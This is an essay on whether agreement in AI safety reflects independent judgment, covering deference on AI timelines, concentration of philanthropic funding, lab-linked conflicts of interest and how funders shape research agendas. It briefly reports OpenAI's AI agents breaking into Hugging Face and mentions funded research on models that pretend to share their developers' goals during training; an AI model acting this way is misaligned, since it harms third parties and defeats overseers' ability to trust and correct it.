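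Debate about AI timelines also differs from the model because people give reasons and state probabilities, which reveal more of their evidence than a choice between two options would. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, the group generally converges on the right one. A forecaster who moves from 30% to 45% after hearing a colleague still reveals some of their own evidence. But much of what people in the field observe about one another is closer to a yes-or-no choice, such as whether someone took a job at a lab, funded a project or signed a letter. Cascades are more likely in these choices than in published forecasts.

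### Whom people followed on AI timelines

To check the suspicion about ten people, Clarke ran a survey in October 2022 that was open to anyone who saw the announcement. It asked the respondents, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, to name in order the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. In *Deference on AI timelines*, Clarke (2023) reports that two answers were each at least twice as common as any other. One was the respondents themselves, meaning they relied on their own impressions, and the other was Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who had written a long report on the subject.

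The middle group consisted of the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. Respondents named each of them roughly twice as often as anyone further down the list. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but left this pattern intact.

Clarke also grouped people whose views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. Cotra and her report, Karnofsky and Christiano formed an Open Philanthropy cluster, and Yudkowsky and MIRI formed another. Three of the five people named most often therefore belonged to one cluster. By the effective-number formula, somebody who listed Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano was probably hearing little more than one expert, though they might have thought they were consulting three.

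The results support a milder version of Clarke's suspicion. A few names dominated, but respondents named a wider variety of people than Clarke had expected, and more of them relied on themselves. Both findings may overstate how independent people's views were. Clarke thought that some of the less popular people were themselves deferring to one of the main clusters, and that people with their own views had more reason to answer the survey. One commenter suggested that the survey had measured whom people *claim* to defer to. Another person who had seen it admitted having been too eager at the time to claim as independent a view that came largely from the people around them.

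The survey's respondents were also self-selected, so they may not represent forum users, let alone the people who make decisions about AI. The survey asked only for a ranking, so its results don't distinguish a respondent who adopted Cotra's view entirely from one who gave it slightly more weight than anyone else's. Respondents also had to decide how much they needed to check a view before it counted as their own judgment rather than deference.

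Respondents gave less weight than Clarke had expected to two outside sources, the forecasting site Metaculus and surveys of AI researchers. Clarke approved, because many of the researchers had given inconsistent answers and forecasting AGI isn't their job. That may be right, but it meant most of the deference stayed within one community. A commenter on Clarke's earlier post described a related habit of "anti-deference", in which people become more confident of short timelines because a critic they don't respect, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, argues against them. Dismissing the same critics in this way correlates people's errors, just as deferring to the same thinkers does.

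The leading thinkers disagreed with one another. In the later dialogue *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch, gave their medians for when AI could do 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed then. Kokotajlo said four years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40, although each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question. Deference to these three would have produced three camps rather than a consensus. It could explain agreement within each camp, but a belief common to all of them needs another explanation, such as shared evidence or the selection of people who already took AI seriously.

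The ranking dates from 2022, and evidence about whom people defer to today is more scattered. Cotra is still prominent, and 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a popular podcast, has since introduced her as very influential for her work on timelines. But she has written that she now defers heavily on timelines to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, because they understand the conceptual arguments about as well as she does and have much more experience with the newest systems. People who still defer to Cotra on timelines are therefore partly deferring to those engineers.

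The leading forecasters also read one another's drafts. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives about a 6% chance that Anthropic's prediction will come true, and thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, among others, for comments or discussion. Such feedback probably improves each forecast, but it also makes the forecasts less independent, so agreement among them is weaker evidence that they are right.

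People now defer to measurements on some questions where they deferred to individuals in 2022. *The most important graph in AI right now*, an 80,000 Hours interview with METR's Beth Barnes, is named after METR's chart of how long a task AI models can complete. Relying on a chart is better than relying on a person because people can inspect the chart's method and see new results as they arrive. But if the tasks behind the chart don't represent real work, everyone who relied on it will be wrong in the same direction.

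### The case for epistemic modesty

The people who deferred to Cotra may still have been right to do so. Few people who need a view on timelines can spend hundreds of hours forming one, and it would be wasteful if they all tried. MichaelA applies the same reasoning to careers. If Alice and Bob disagree about which problem matters most, but each is better suited to the problem the other favors, they may both do more good by swapping problems.

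Lewis defends a much stronger position. This form of epistemic modesty requires people to give their own conviction no more weight than that of any one equally reliable person, and to give more weight to the convictions of more reliable people. In practice this usually means believing what the relevant experts agree on, and having little confidence in any answer when they disagree.

The main argument is about symmetry. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have shared all their reasons, but Adam still thinks it 80% likely that a certain tree is an oak and Beatrice thinks it 40% likely. An outsider who knew only this should settle on 60%, and over thousands of such trees would make smaller errors by averaging their estimates than by always siding with one of them. Adam and Beatrice know everything the outsider knows about their reliability, so they should settle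 on 60% too. If Adam objects that he finds the shape of the leaves convincing, Lewis replies that Adam's 80% already takes the leaves into account, so he would be counting them twice.

Lewis asks people who set expert opinion aside because the experts are biased or have a poor record, "How are you better?" Amateurs may have the same biases and know less. Even people with a reputation for being right against the consensus seem to Lewis to do better than chance but still be wrong more often than not.

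But it is often unclear who the experts are. Lewis points out that in the early 1940s, explosives specialists would generally have said that no vastly more powerful explosive was coming, while Manhattan Project physicists would have said that one was. Someone deferring about AI has to make a similar choice between machine learning researchers and AI safety specialists, whose median forecasts have been years apart. Lewis accepts that choosing whom to trust and working out how independent people's opinions are come close to assessing the original question oneself.

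Strong modesty also works less well as more people adopt it. Averaging cancels only the errors people make independently, and peers who have already averaged one another's opinions have fewer independent errors left to cancel. If everyone deferred, the community would also stop discovering anything. To address both problems, Lewis suggests that people develop and publish their own impressions while privately betting on the consensus. The philosophy paper *Six Roles for Inclination* similarly argues that a group can be more accurate if members who defer to experts also keep track of what still seems right to them.

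This would work if people could do it. But it requires researchers to spend years developing ideas they think are probably wrong, and Lewis admits that most people may not be able to stand that. Perhaps those who do original work have to be overconfident. If so, the consensus depends on immodest people, and a field that hires and promotes for agreement with the consensus will have fewer of them.

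People also disagree about which of the two beliefs to act on. A commenter on MichaelA's post argued that if everyone chose their work by their own impressions, the community's efforts would be spread across many possibilities, whereas people acting on one shared belief might all prepare for the most popular scenario. MichaelA replied that a community could spread its efforts deliberately. The commenter answered that this requires someone to know what everybody else is working on, and suggested that people take a job they are less convinced by when someone with that knowledge offers it. That may be practical, but it gives whoever pays for the jobs a lot of influence.

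### How much weight should Yudkowsky's estimates get?

The best-known argument against deferring to one particular person is Ben Garfinkel's *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022). Garfinkel accepted that it is reasonable for newcomers to defer to people who know more, and that Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone and had developed many of the original arguments. But he argued that Yudkowsky had made some dramatic prediction about technology at each stage of his career that proved wrong or overconfident. As a young man, for example, Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within about a decade. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers.

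Garfinkel wrote the post after Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", an essay that treated human extinction from AI as almost certain. The essay drew a strong reaction despite containing hardly any new arguments. Garfinkel takes this as evidence that many people were responding to Yudkowsky's opinion itself, and doubts that the same essay by anyone else would have had nearly as much effect.

People often defer to a theory's pioneers, and Garfinkel agrees that this is usually reasonable. But a pioneer may be attached to the theory, and may have been early only because they were confident before the evidence justified it. Someone who first dismissed the theory and later accepted it has at least shown a willingness to change their mind.

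An alignment researcher replied, agreeing that people were relying too much on Yudkowsky's exact views but arguing that the post drew far too strong a conclusion from a mixed record. The researcher argued that anyone who breaks new ground will make some bad predictions, and that people with cleaner records mostly have them because they never made any big claims. Judging people this way would also favour those who report cautious overall beliefs over those who publish bold impressions, so the community would end up deferring to people who were themselves deferring. The researcher thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had an exceptional record on that. The researcher saw the effective altruism community's move towards his views over the previous decade as better evidence than any list of failed predictions.

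Garfinkel answered that being an innovative thinker is different from giving reliable probabilities. By 2022, he argued, the community already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was nearer 5% or 99%. He also conceded that he had picked the examples that came to mind first, that on reflection he might have left one out, and that he had not done enough to show how to weigh Yudkowsky's mistakes against his experience.

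Garfinkel seems right that Yudkowsky's ideas can deserve close attention even if his probabilities don't deserve special weight. The community's move towards Yudkowsky is also weaker evidence than the reply implies. It counts in his favour if people moved because they had examined his arguments or seen AI develop as he predicted, but the reaction to "Death with Dignity" suggests that at least some moved because they respected him, or respected others he had persuaded. Those people added no evidence beyond his own opinion.

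## How concentrated the funding is

A dominant grantmaker could also spread one opinion widely by choosing who gets paid to work on AI strategy. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, but estimates of its share range from under a fifth to over three quarters, depending on the year and whose spending they count.

### Coefficient Giving's share

Estimates from mid-2026 cover eleven funders. Most are best guesses from public information, here in millions of dollars:

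| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 6–19 | 10–23 |
| Total | 541–554 | 1,780–1,793 |

The ranges allow for two small funds whose annual giving is uncertain. On these figures, Coefficient Giving provided about 73% of the money in 2025 and will provide about 56% in 2026.

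One funder's share doesn't show how the others divide the rest. Economists who study market power use the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares. For n funders of equal size it equals 1/n, so its inverse gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. For 2025, Coefficient Giving's squared share is about 0.53 and the others add 0.02 between them. The index is therefore 0.55, which makes the eleven funders about as concentrated as 1.8 equal ones. For 2026 the equivalent number is about 2.7.

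Most of the improvement between the two years comes from two rough estimates. Longview, which mainly advises wealthy donors, reported about $177 million of new giving in the first half of 2026, and the estimate doubles this to cover the full year. The OpenAI Foundation planned to give away $1 billion across all its causes, and the $250 million for AI is a guess that also has to cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. In the extreme case where Longview gave nothing more after June and none of the OpenAI Foundation's money counted as AI safety, Coefficient Giving's share would be about 73% again, so the fall to 56% is not reliable.

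Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2026 could be too high. In its March 2026 letter, Berger warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because some teams might spend their scarce time starting organizations that could absorb more money later. If it gave $400 million again and everyone else gave the estimated amounts, its share would drop to 34%. The 2025 figure is probably too low, because it includes only grants that Coefficient Giving has published. Another $100 million in unpublished AI grants would raise its 2025 share to about 77%.

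Some money is also counted twice. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now makes its own grants. Lightcone Commons started with money from Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and Jaan Tallinn, who also finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The sums are too small to change the totals much, but the eleven funders have fewer than eleven separate sources of money.

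More than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed to all causes in 2025 came from donors other than Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. If the proportion was the same for AI, the couple supplied a little under 60% of the listed AI safety money. But who chooses the grants probably affects the spread of opinion more than who pays for them. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and works closely with Coefficient Giving, whose employees investigate grants for it and for the other donors.

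### Earlier years, labs and governments

The field was tiny until recently. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which covers the years to 2024, cites an estimate that all AI safety spending in 2017 came to about $9 million. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund about $4 million. Open Philanthropy gave 57% of the three funders' total, and the inverse Herfindahl index was 2.1, so funding seems to have been slightly less concentrated in 2023 than in 2025.

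Figures for single years can mislead, because Open Philanthropy often made one large grant to cover several years, such as $11 million in 2021 for five years of work at a Berkeley research centre. Over the whole period, it gave about $336 million. The two smaller funds and the short-lived FTX Future Fund together gave about $95 million, so Open Philanthropy gave 78% of the total. That share leaves out some of its influence, because it also supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022.

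These figures leave out what labs and governments spend. McAleese estimated the labs' contribution in 2023 by multiplying the size of each safety team by a typical salary, then doubling the result to cover overheads. For OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the smaller company Conjecture, this came to about $32 million, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million. Academic research that the usual funders did not pay for came to about $11 million. Including both lowers Open Philanthropy's share for 2023 from 57% to 37%.

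Britain also announced £100 million that year for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. Counting it all as 2023 spending would cut Open Philanthropy's share to 18%, but the taskforce very likely didn't spend it all that year. Government funding also isn't always separate from Open Philanthropy's, which supplied $5 million of the $20 million American National Science Foundation programme that provided most of the academic total.

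The labs have grown since then. Anthropic had 164 employees in McAleese's estimate and 5,300 when it went public in November 2026. If labs and governments together spent $1.2 billion on AI safety in 2026, Coefficient Giving's expected share would be a third instead of 56%. At McAleese's figure of $600,000 per person, $1.2 billion would pay for about 2,000 people. The labs may have that many safety researchers, depending on whether work that makes a product more reliable counts as safety research.

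The broad count is the right one for identifying who pays the people in the alleged consensus, since many of them work for labs or governments. It is less useful for judging how many funders an independent researcher can choose from. Someone who wants to argue that Anthropic should stop training new models can't expect Anthropic's safety budget to fund the work, and may find that only a handful of foundations would consider the proposal.

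For such a person, the number of funders can matter more than their relative size, because one acceptance is enough. Suppose every funder would reject an unorthodox proposal 80% of the time. Eleven funders deciding independently would all reject it only 9% of the time, even if one of them had nearly all the money. But small funders can rarely keep a whole organization going. In McAleese's data, the median AI safety grant was about $257,000 at Open Philanthropy, $100,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and $25,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund, which is enough to support one person for a few months.

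Funding for AI governance and policy is harder to measure. Coefficient Giving reports that its technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. That leaves at most $243 million of the $400 million in published AI grants for governance, policy, training programmes and everything else. Coefficient Giving's public lists are probably incomplete, however, so unpublished policy grants could make the true figure higher. The lists show only 226 AI grants in all, and the technical team made more than 200, which would leave implausibly few for the other work.

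A dominant funder may also matter more in policy than in other areas. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that the source of a policy group's money affects how others see it, so a conservative group benefits from recognisably conservative donors and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. It also says that some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI may not be a good fit for Good Ventures. If no other funder supports them, the funded part of the policy debate will lean towards one side of politics, whatever the total budget.

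### Whether new donors bring new judgment

The inverse Herfindahl index measures how widely the money is spread and assumes nothing about whether funders think alike. To allow for that, treat each dollar as a vote and suppose that any two funders' errors have correlation r. If H is the Herfindahl index, the effective number of voices is then

m = 1 / (H + r(1 − H))

With equal-sized funders, this is the same formula as before. It gives the 2.7 funders expected for 2026 when r is zero, but 1.8 when r is about 0.3, which is the same as the figure for 2025 if that year's funders were fully independent. So a moderate tendency for funders to make the same mistakes would cancel the apparent gain from a year of new donors.

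The new donors could be alike because the same arguments persuaded them, or because their fortunes depend on the same companies. Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic has drawn the most attention to the second possibility. He was one of the company's earliest investors and served as a nonvoting observer on its board. He and Tuna moved the stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it, according to a November 2026 New York Times article quoted at length in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026). The stake was worth billions of dollars by the time Anthropic went public. A spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

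Moskovitz criticised the company on the day it listed. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," he told the newspaper, adding that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. An investor worried about the share price would be unlikely to say this that day, so it is decent evidence that he isn't keeping quiet to protect his stake. Grantees can't infer from it how he or his advisers would react if a grantee criticised Anthropic more harshly than he does. Because the nonprofit is secret, outsiders also can't check whether any AI safety organization's budget depends on the shares.

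Future giving from Anthropic's founders and staff could be far larger. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) reports that the seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. If they gave 1% of that to AI safety each year, they would outspend Coefficient Giving's whole expected AI budget for 2026. Anthropic also matches employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027, so little of this money has reached anyone yet. Much of it may go to global health, animal welfare or causes with no connection to effective altruism.

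Thousands of Anthropic employees choosing for themselves what to fund would be less independent than the same number of donors picked at random. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) notes that many of the company's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, and anyone who joined presumably thought that building advanced AI carefully was better than not building it. If a thousand such donors gave equal amounts and their errors had a correlation of 0.6, they would be equivalent to only 1.7 independent donors. They would probably disagree about many individual projects, but nearly all of them might decline to fund a campaign to stop frontier development.

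Two other funders are tied to labs by ownership. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large part of OpenAI, and Wojciech Zaremba, one of the company's co-founders, leads the team that makes its AI grants. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announces a fund that will hold 5% of the company's shares, if stockholders approve, and may receive another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. At the offer price, the initial 5% would be worth about $75 billion. The fund may pay for useful things, but Anthropic will own it outright, so it can't count as an independent source on questions about Anthropic.

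### Dependence on share prices

One fear is that people who check AI companies will come to rely on those companies' success. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in two outside organizations to investigate, one of which was Redwood Research. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient Giving helped Redwood get started and still funds it. In the same interview, Berger, the CEO, expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that this extra giving depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public, and concludes that independent scrutiny is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations", like a financial contract whose value follows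 the price of a share.

That is a better description of a possible future than of 2026. Moskovitz made his fortune from Facebook and the software company Asana, so most of Coefficient Giving's money does not obviously depend on AI labs. Of the funding expected in 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's 14% is the only large share from a donor known to hold mainly stock in an AI lab. But if even a small fraction of the new wealth goes to AI safety, it could exceed the older funding within a few years.

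It could then affect the field without any donor putting pressure on anyone. Suppose an evaluator receives equal amounts from three foundations, all of which hold mostly Anthropic shares. The Herfindahl index would show three funders. If the evaluator found a serious flaw in Anthropic's models and the share price halved, all three foundations would lose up to half their wealth, and the evaluator would have good reason to worry about its next grant. The price can also fall that fast for less dramatic reasons. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, and Nolan reported nine days later that it had fallen closer to $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, the founders' $112 billion pledge would be worth about $75 billion.

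The evaluators' rules on conflicts of interest mostly concern direct links with the labs. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that frontier labs should not own, govern or have other significant business with the organizations that evaluate them, or pay those organizations according to what they find. It also says that evaluators should disclose and mitigate potential conflicts. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman objects that the forum's detailed standard still lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. That gap looks easy to close, at least for large donors, and the secrecy about Moskovitz's former stake shows why closing it would help.

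Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a broader complaint in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that pay for evaluators, while staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether anyone would trust a safety evaluator of oil companies if its money came from a charity endowed by oil investors. He anticipates the objection that some of these investors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and replies that the problem lies in the structure rather than in anyone's intentions. He is right that a transfer to charity need not reassure the public. His argument shows why people might doubt evaluations, but it does not show that any evaluation has been softened.

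Some people inside this network have harshly criticized Anthropic. Bak-Coleman cites Guidelight, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, as an example of evaluators' close ties to labs and their funders. Yet Steven Adler, a co-founder of Guidelight, told Nolan that "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knew thought it the company most likely to get everyone killed. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a statement against Anthropic that appeared just before the listing, with Nobel and Turing prize winners among its signers. The Center for AI Safety, which seems to have organized the statement, received $4 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. Shared funding has evidently not prevented public attacks on the lab in which the main donor invested. It could still have discouraged less prominent people from criticizing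 Anthropic, but there would be no record of their silence.

### The funders' reply

Coefficient Giving accepts much of the criticism. In October 2025, still under its old name, it said that it and Good Ventures made up "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and asked other donors to correct both organizations' blind spots. It admitted it had been slow to see that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive, and said it was glad the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had paid for some of that research in the meantime. It also reported that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source, and that it had sometimes offered to match other donors' gifts to help grantees achieve this.

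Tuna gives a similar account in an interview with Stanford PACS, describing the change of name to Coefficient Giving as the start of an openly multidonor organization. Pollard quotes Berger as saying in July 2026, about the coming wave of AI philanthropy, "I do not expect us to play an overwhelmingly dominant role." Berger also thought the organization might grow a lot.

These are unusual things for a dominant funder to say, and they seem no reason to criticize it. But Coefficient Giving also advises more than 20 individual donors on AI safety and offers to build portfolios of grants for them. A donor who uses this advice to find good projects that Good Ventures turned down adds a separate judgment as well as money. One who just accepts the recommended portfolio is closer to Goldman's non-discriminating reflector. If a think tank limits Good Ventures to 40% of its budget and gets the other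 60% from donors who accept the recommended portfolio, its accounts will show several funders, but the same staff will have recommended all the grants.

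## How a dominant funder shapes what gets studied

When the same staff recommend most of a field's grants, they influence what the field believes whether or not they try to. Their choice of grantees affects which methods spread and who trains newcomers. They also publish lists of the research they want and help start organizations. Applicants try to guess what the staff will like, and critics may decide to keep quiet.

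### Choosing whom to fund

In the early 1980s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Irregular heartbeats set off most heart attacks, so some researchers, including Joel Morganroth, counted a drug as effective if it made irregular heartbeats less frequent, which took days or weeks to show. A more cautious group at Harvard measured whether patients survived, which took years and cost far more. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe how drug companies funded Morganroth and others with similar methods, and arranged for him to chair a conference on how the government should evaluate the drugs. When Robert Winkle, another researcher they funded, noticed potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. Counting irregular heartbeats became the standard method,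 even among researchers who took no industry money. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By then the drugs had killed an estimated tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth recommended the same methods before he worked with the companies. They chose him because of what he already believed, and their money made him prolific and influential.

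Holman and Bruner built a model to check that this can happen even if money doesn't affect anyone's judgment, consciously or unconsciously. In the model, 20 researchers compare two treatments, one that works 50% of the time and one that works 45% of the time.

1. Researchers measure success in slightly different ways, so one may find that the worse treatment works 49% of the time and another that it works 42% of the time.
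2. In each round, researchers run tests of whichever treatment they think is better. They update their beliefs rationally from their own results and those of colleagues they are in touch with.
3. Occasionally someone leaves, and a newcomer learns a method from one of the others. Researchers who run more tests train more newcomers.
4. A company that sells the worse treatment pays for extra tests by any researcher whose method makes it look more than three percentage points better than it is.

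Even modest funding made the researchers much less likely to settle on the better treatment, and larger sums made them less likely still. The company had no effect when everyone used the same method, because it then couldn't select researchers by the method they used.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly a method can spread this way, even if no researcher changes their mind. Suppose that half the researchers use a method the company likes, that everyone runs 75 tests a round, and that the company pays each researcher using its preferred method to run another 100. Those researchers then run 70% of all tests. If newcomers learn from researchers in proportion to the number of tests each one runs, the favoured method will be used by 70% of the first new generation, 84% of the second and 93% of the third.

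More funders can make the problem worse. When Holman and Bruner added to their model a public agency that rewarded the most productive researchers, it gave too much of its money to the researchers the company favoured, because company funding had made them productive. The agency helped only if it ignored company-funded tests when it judged applicants. New AI safety donors could make the same mistake, since the applicants with the best records will often be the ones Open Philanthropy has funded for years.

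In this model the company knows from the start whose methods suit it. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, thought this unrealistic, so they built a version in which the company has to learn from researchers' results whom to fund. The company could still keep the researchers from agreeing on the truth, especially when their methods varied a lot. A second funder that chose researchers at random counteracted much of the bias.

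Coefficient Giving has no product to sell, and both models assume that the company prefers the wrong answer, so neither can show that a funder's favourites are wrong. The same process would speed up discovery if the funder had good judgment. But suppose that grantmakers consider people who worry about loss of control to be better thinkers. They will fund more of these people, who will then write more and train more students. Newcomers will find a literature that expresses more worry than the original researchers felt, even if the money did not influence any grantee's views.

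### Ideas that a funder cannot see

A funder can also narrow a field by preferring proposals it knows how to judge. *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, by Avin, models possible projects as points on a map, where similar projects are close together and height represents the value of a project's results. Scientists spend two to seven years on a project, then try to move to the best neighbouring one, for which they need a new grant. Completing a project uses up the value at its point. A major discovery also lowers the value of similar projects and raises the value of a group of projects elsewhere on the map. The funder can see the value only of projects similar to past or present ones.

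Avin simulated several ways of choosing projects. One, which resembles peer review, funds the most valuable projects the funder can see. Another picks projects by lottery. A mixed scheme spends half the money on the best visible projects and half on a lottery among projects the funder can't see. Over 50 simulated years, on maps with at least 10,000 possible projects, the lottery and the mixed scheme generally produced more valuable results than the scheme resembling peer review. When discoveries could change the map, they did about as well as an imaginary funder who could see the whole map.

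These results depend on how well reviewers can judge projects unlike earlier ones. Peer review does as well as the lottery if they can judge quite unfamiliar projects, although the mixed scheme keeps its advantage until they can judge even less familiar ones. There is some evidence that real reviewers have trouble with unfamiliar work. Avin cites a 2016 study in which reviewers gave proposals much lower scores when more than 70% of the terms describing them were new to the literature.

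The case for lotteries in AI strategy is weaker than this suggests. The worst project in Avin's model achieves nothing, whereas a clumsy campaign for AI regulation could harm better ones. Avin says that the results do not extend to funders who back people instead of projects. Open Philanthropy often did this in its early AI grants, which left grantees free to explore. Having more funders would not necessarily lead to more exploration either. Arora, Hasan and Miles (2025) point out in *If You Had One Shot* that people who choose independently may all choose the most promising approach, whereas a single large funder can choose to spread its grants across several approaches.

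### Calls for proposals

A funder can influence research before anyone applies, by announcing what it wants. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) sorted Open Philanthropy's published grants by topic. The analyst found $28 million in technical safety grants so far that year, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do and how they behave. Most of these grants were connected to a single call for proposals on benchmarks for language models. The analyst projected that funding for everything else would be 83% lower than in 2022.

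The count took a few hours, and the analyst classified most grants by their names alone. Coefficient Giving's figure for 2024 is $46 million, which is $18 million more than the analyst counted. Some of the difference was probably later grants, and some may reflect a different definition of technical safety. Evaluations received 41% of the $46 million if none of the missing money went to them, and 80% if all of it did. Even if none of it did, funding for other technical work fell by 57% from the analyst's figure for 2022.

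The analyst worried that evaluations would reveal when dangerous AI systems had arrived without stopping anyone from building them. The situation somewhat resembles that of the heart drugs, since a test score is quick to produce but learning whether people can keep control of a system may take years. But evaluators seldom claim that measuring a danger removes it. Governments and labs wanted tests too, so Open Philanthropy may have been responding to a real need.

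In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas. Open Philanthropy was especially eager to fund eight topics, such as whether models only pretend to share their developers' goals during training. It set a high bar for three: AI designs that are easier to understand, new approaches to aligning superintelligence, and conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI. It encouraged applicants who were considering several areas to avoid those three. The call helped raise technical safety grants to $157 million that year.

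Open Philanthropy said that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew, which were not necessarily the most important, and that it expected to fund some work outside them. In Avin's terms, it favoured the visible part of the map but allowed for some work beyond it.

The high bar for conceptual research most affects whether agreement in the field is evidence. Experiments can show how a model misbehaves in a laboratory, but arguing that the field has misunderstood the danger would probably require conceptual work. Funders have good reasons to be choosy about such work, because weak work is easy to produce and hard to tell from strong work. But if they are choosier about the research most likely to challenge a field's premises, those premises will get less scrutiny.

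### Founding organizations

Coefficient Giving also helps create the organizations it funds. It reports that for many of its best grants, it first had to recruit a founder or in effect incubate the organization. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a side project by students linked to a Stanford group, which became the training programme MATS. MATS began with a cohort of five fellows and now runs several cohorts a year of about 100 people each. It accepts 4–7% of applicants and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. MATS therefore has a large effect on which methods newcomers learn, even if its funder never suggests a mentor or a topic.

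In AI governance, Open Philanthropy gave $55 million in 2019 to launch Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which advises American policymakers on technology and national security. It gave the much older think tank RAND more than $15 million in 2023. It also supports the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford, trains researchers and publishes its own work. Finally, it supports the Horizon fellowships, which place people with technical expertise in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

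These grants closely match the priorities an Open Philanthropy grantmaker described in 2024, which were developing talent and producing basic knowledge, not advocating for particular policies. The research topics also fit those priorities. CSET has studied chips and China's AI industry, GovAI has studied how to regulate frontier models, and RAND has studied how to protect them from theft. None of these organizations campaigns to halt AI development. One critic on LessWrong complained that people in Open Philanthropy's network prioritise working with AI companies and national security interests, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund has funded groups that try to restrict AI.

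The match between the funder's priorities and its grantees' work doesn't show that money changed anyone's conclusions, because the funder would have looked for organizations that shared its priorities anyway. RAND had its own reputation and other clients long before these grants, so it could have turned them down. CSET would not have existed in the same form without its founding grant, so the funder's view of what was worth studying mattered much more there.

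### Guessing what the funder wants

The same grantmaker wrote that Open Philanthropy turns down the vast majority of opportunities it sees, and that most guesses about its reasons were wrong. Applicants who don't know why a proposal failed have to guess, and their guess affects their next proposal whether or not it is right.

Suppose a researcher thinks her own idea is 50% more valuable than a starred topic, but the starred topic is twice as likely to win a grant. If she wants to do as much good as she can, she should propose the starred topic. This improves her research if the funder is right about which topics matter. If the funder is wrong, it will still receive many proposals on its favourite topics and may conclude that the field agrees with it.

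Applicants also have a reason to adopt a funder's language. Open Philanthropy told applicants to its 2025 call that it might ask them to connect their proposals to two scenarios that concerned it, both involving AI systems with harmful goals of their own. That is a reasonable way to find relevant work. But someone who studies how AI models work internally out of curiosity can easily write a paragraph about loss of control, and a reader who counts such paragraphs will overestimate how many researchers are worried about it.

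*Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) summarises a podcast with Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization that runs LessWrong. Habryka argues that Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, became more worried about his reputation in 2023 or early 2024, and that this severely restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. By his account, projects now had to pose an obviously low risk to Moskovitz's reputation, not just a low one. If he is right, projects that took a long time to explain were at a disadvantage however safe they were.

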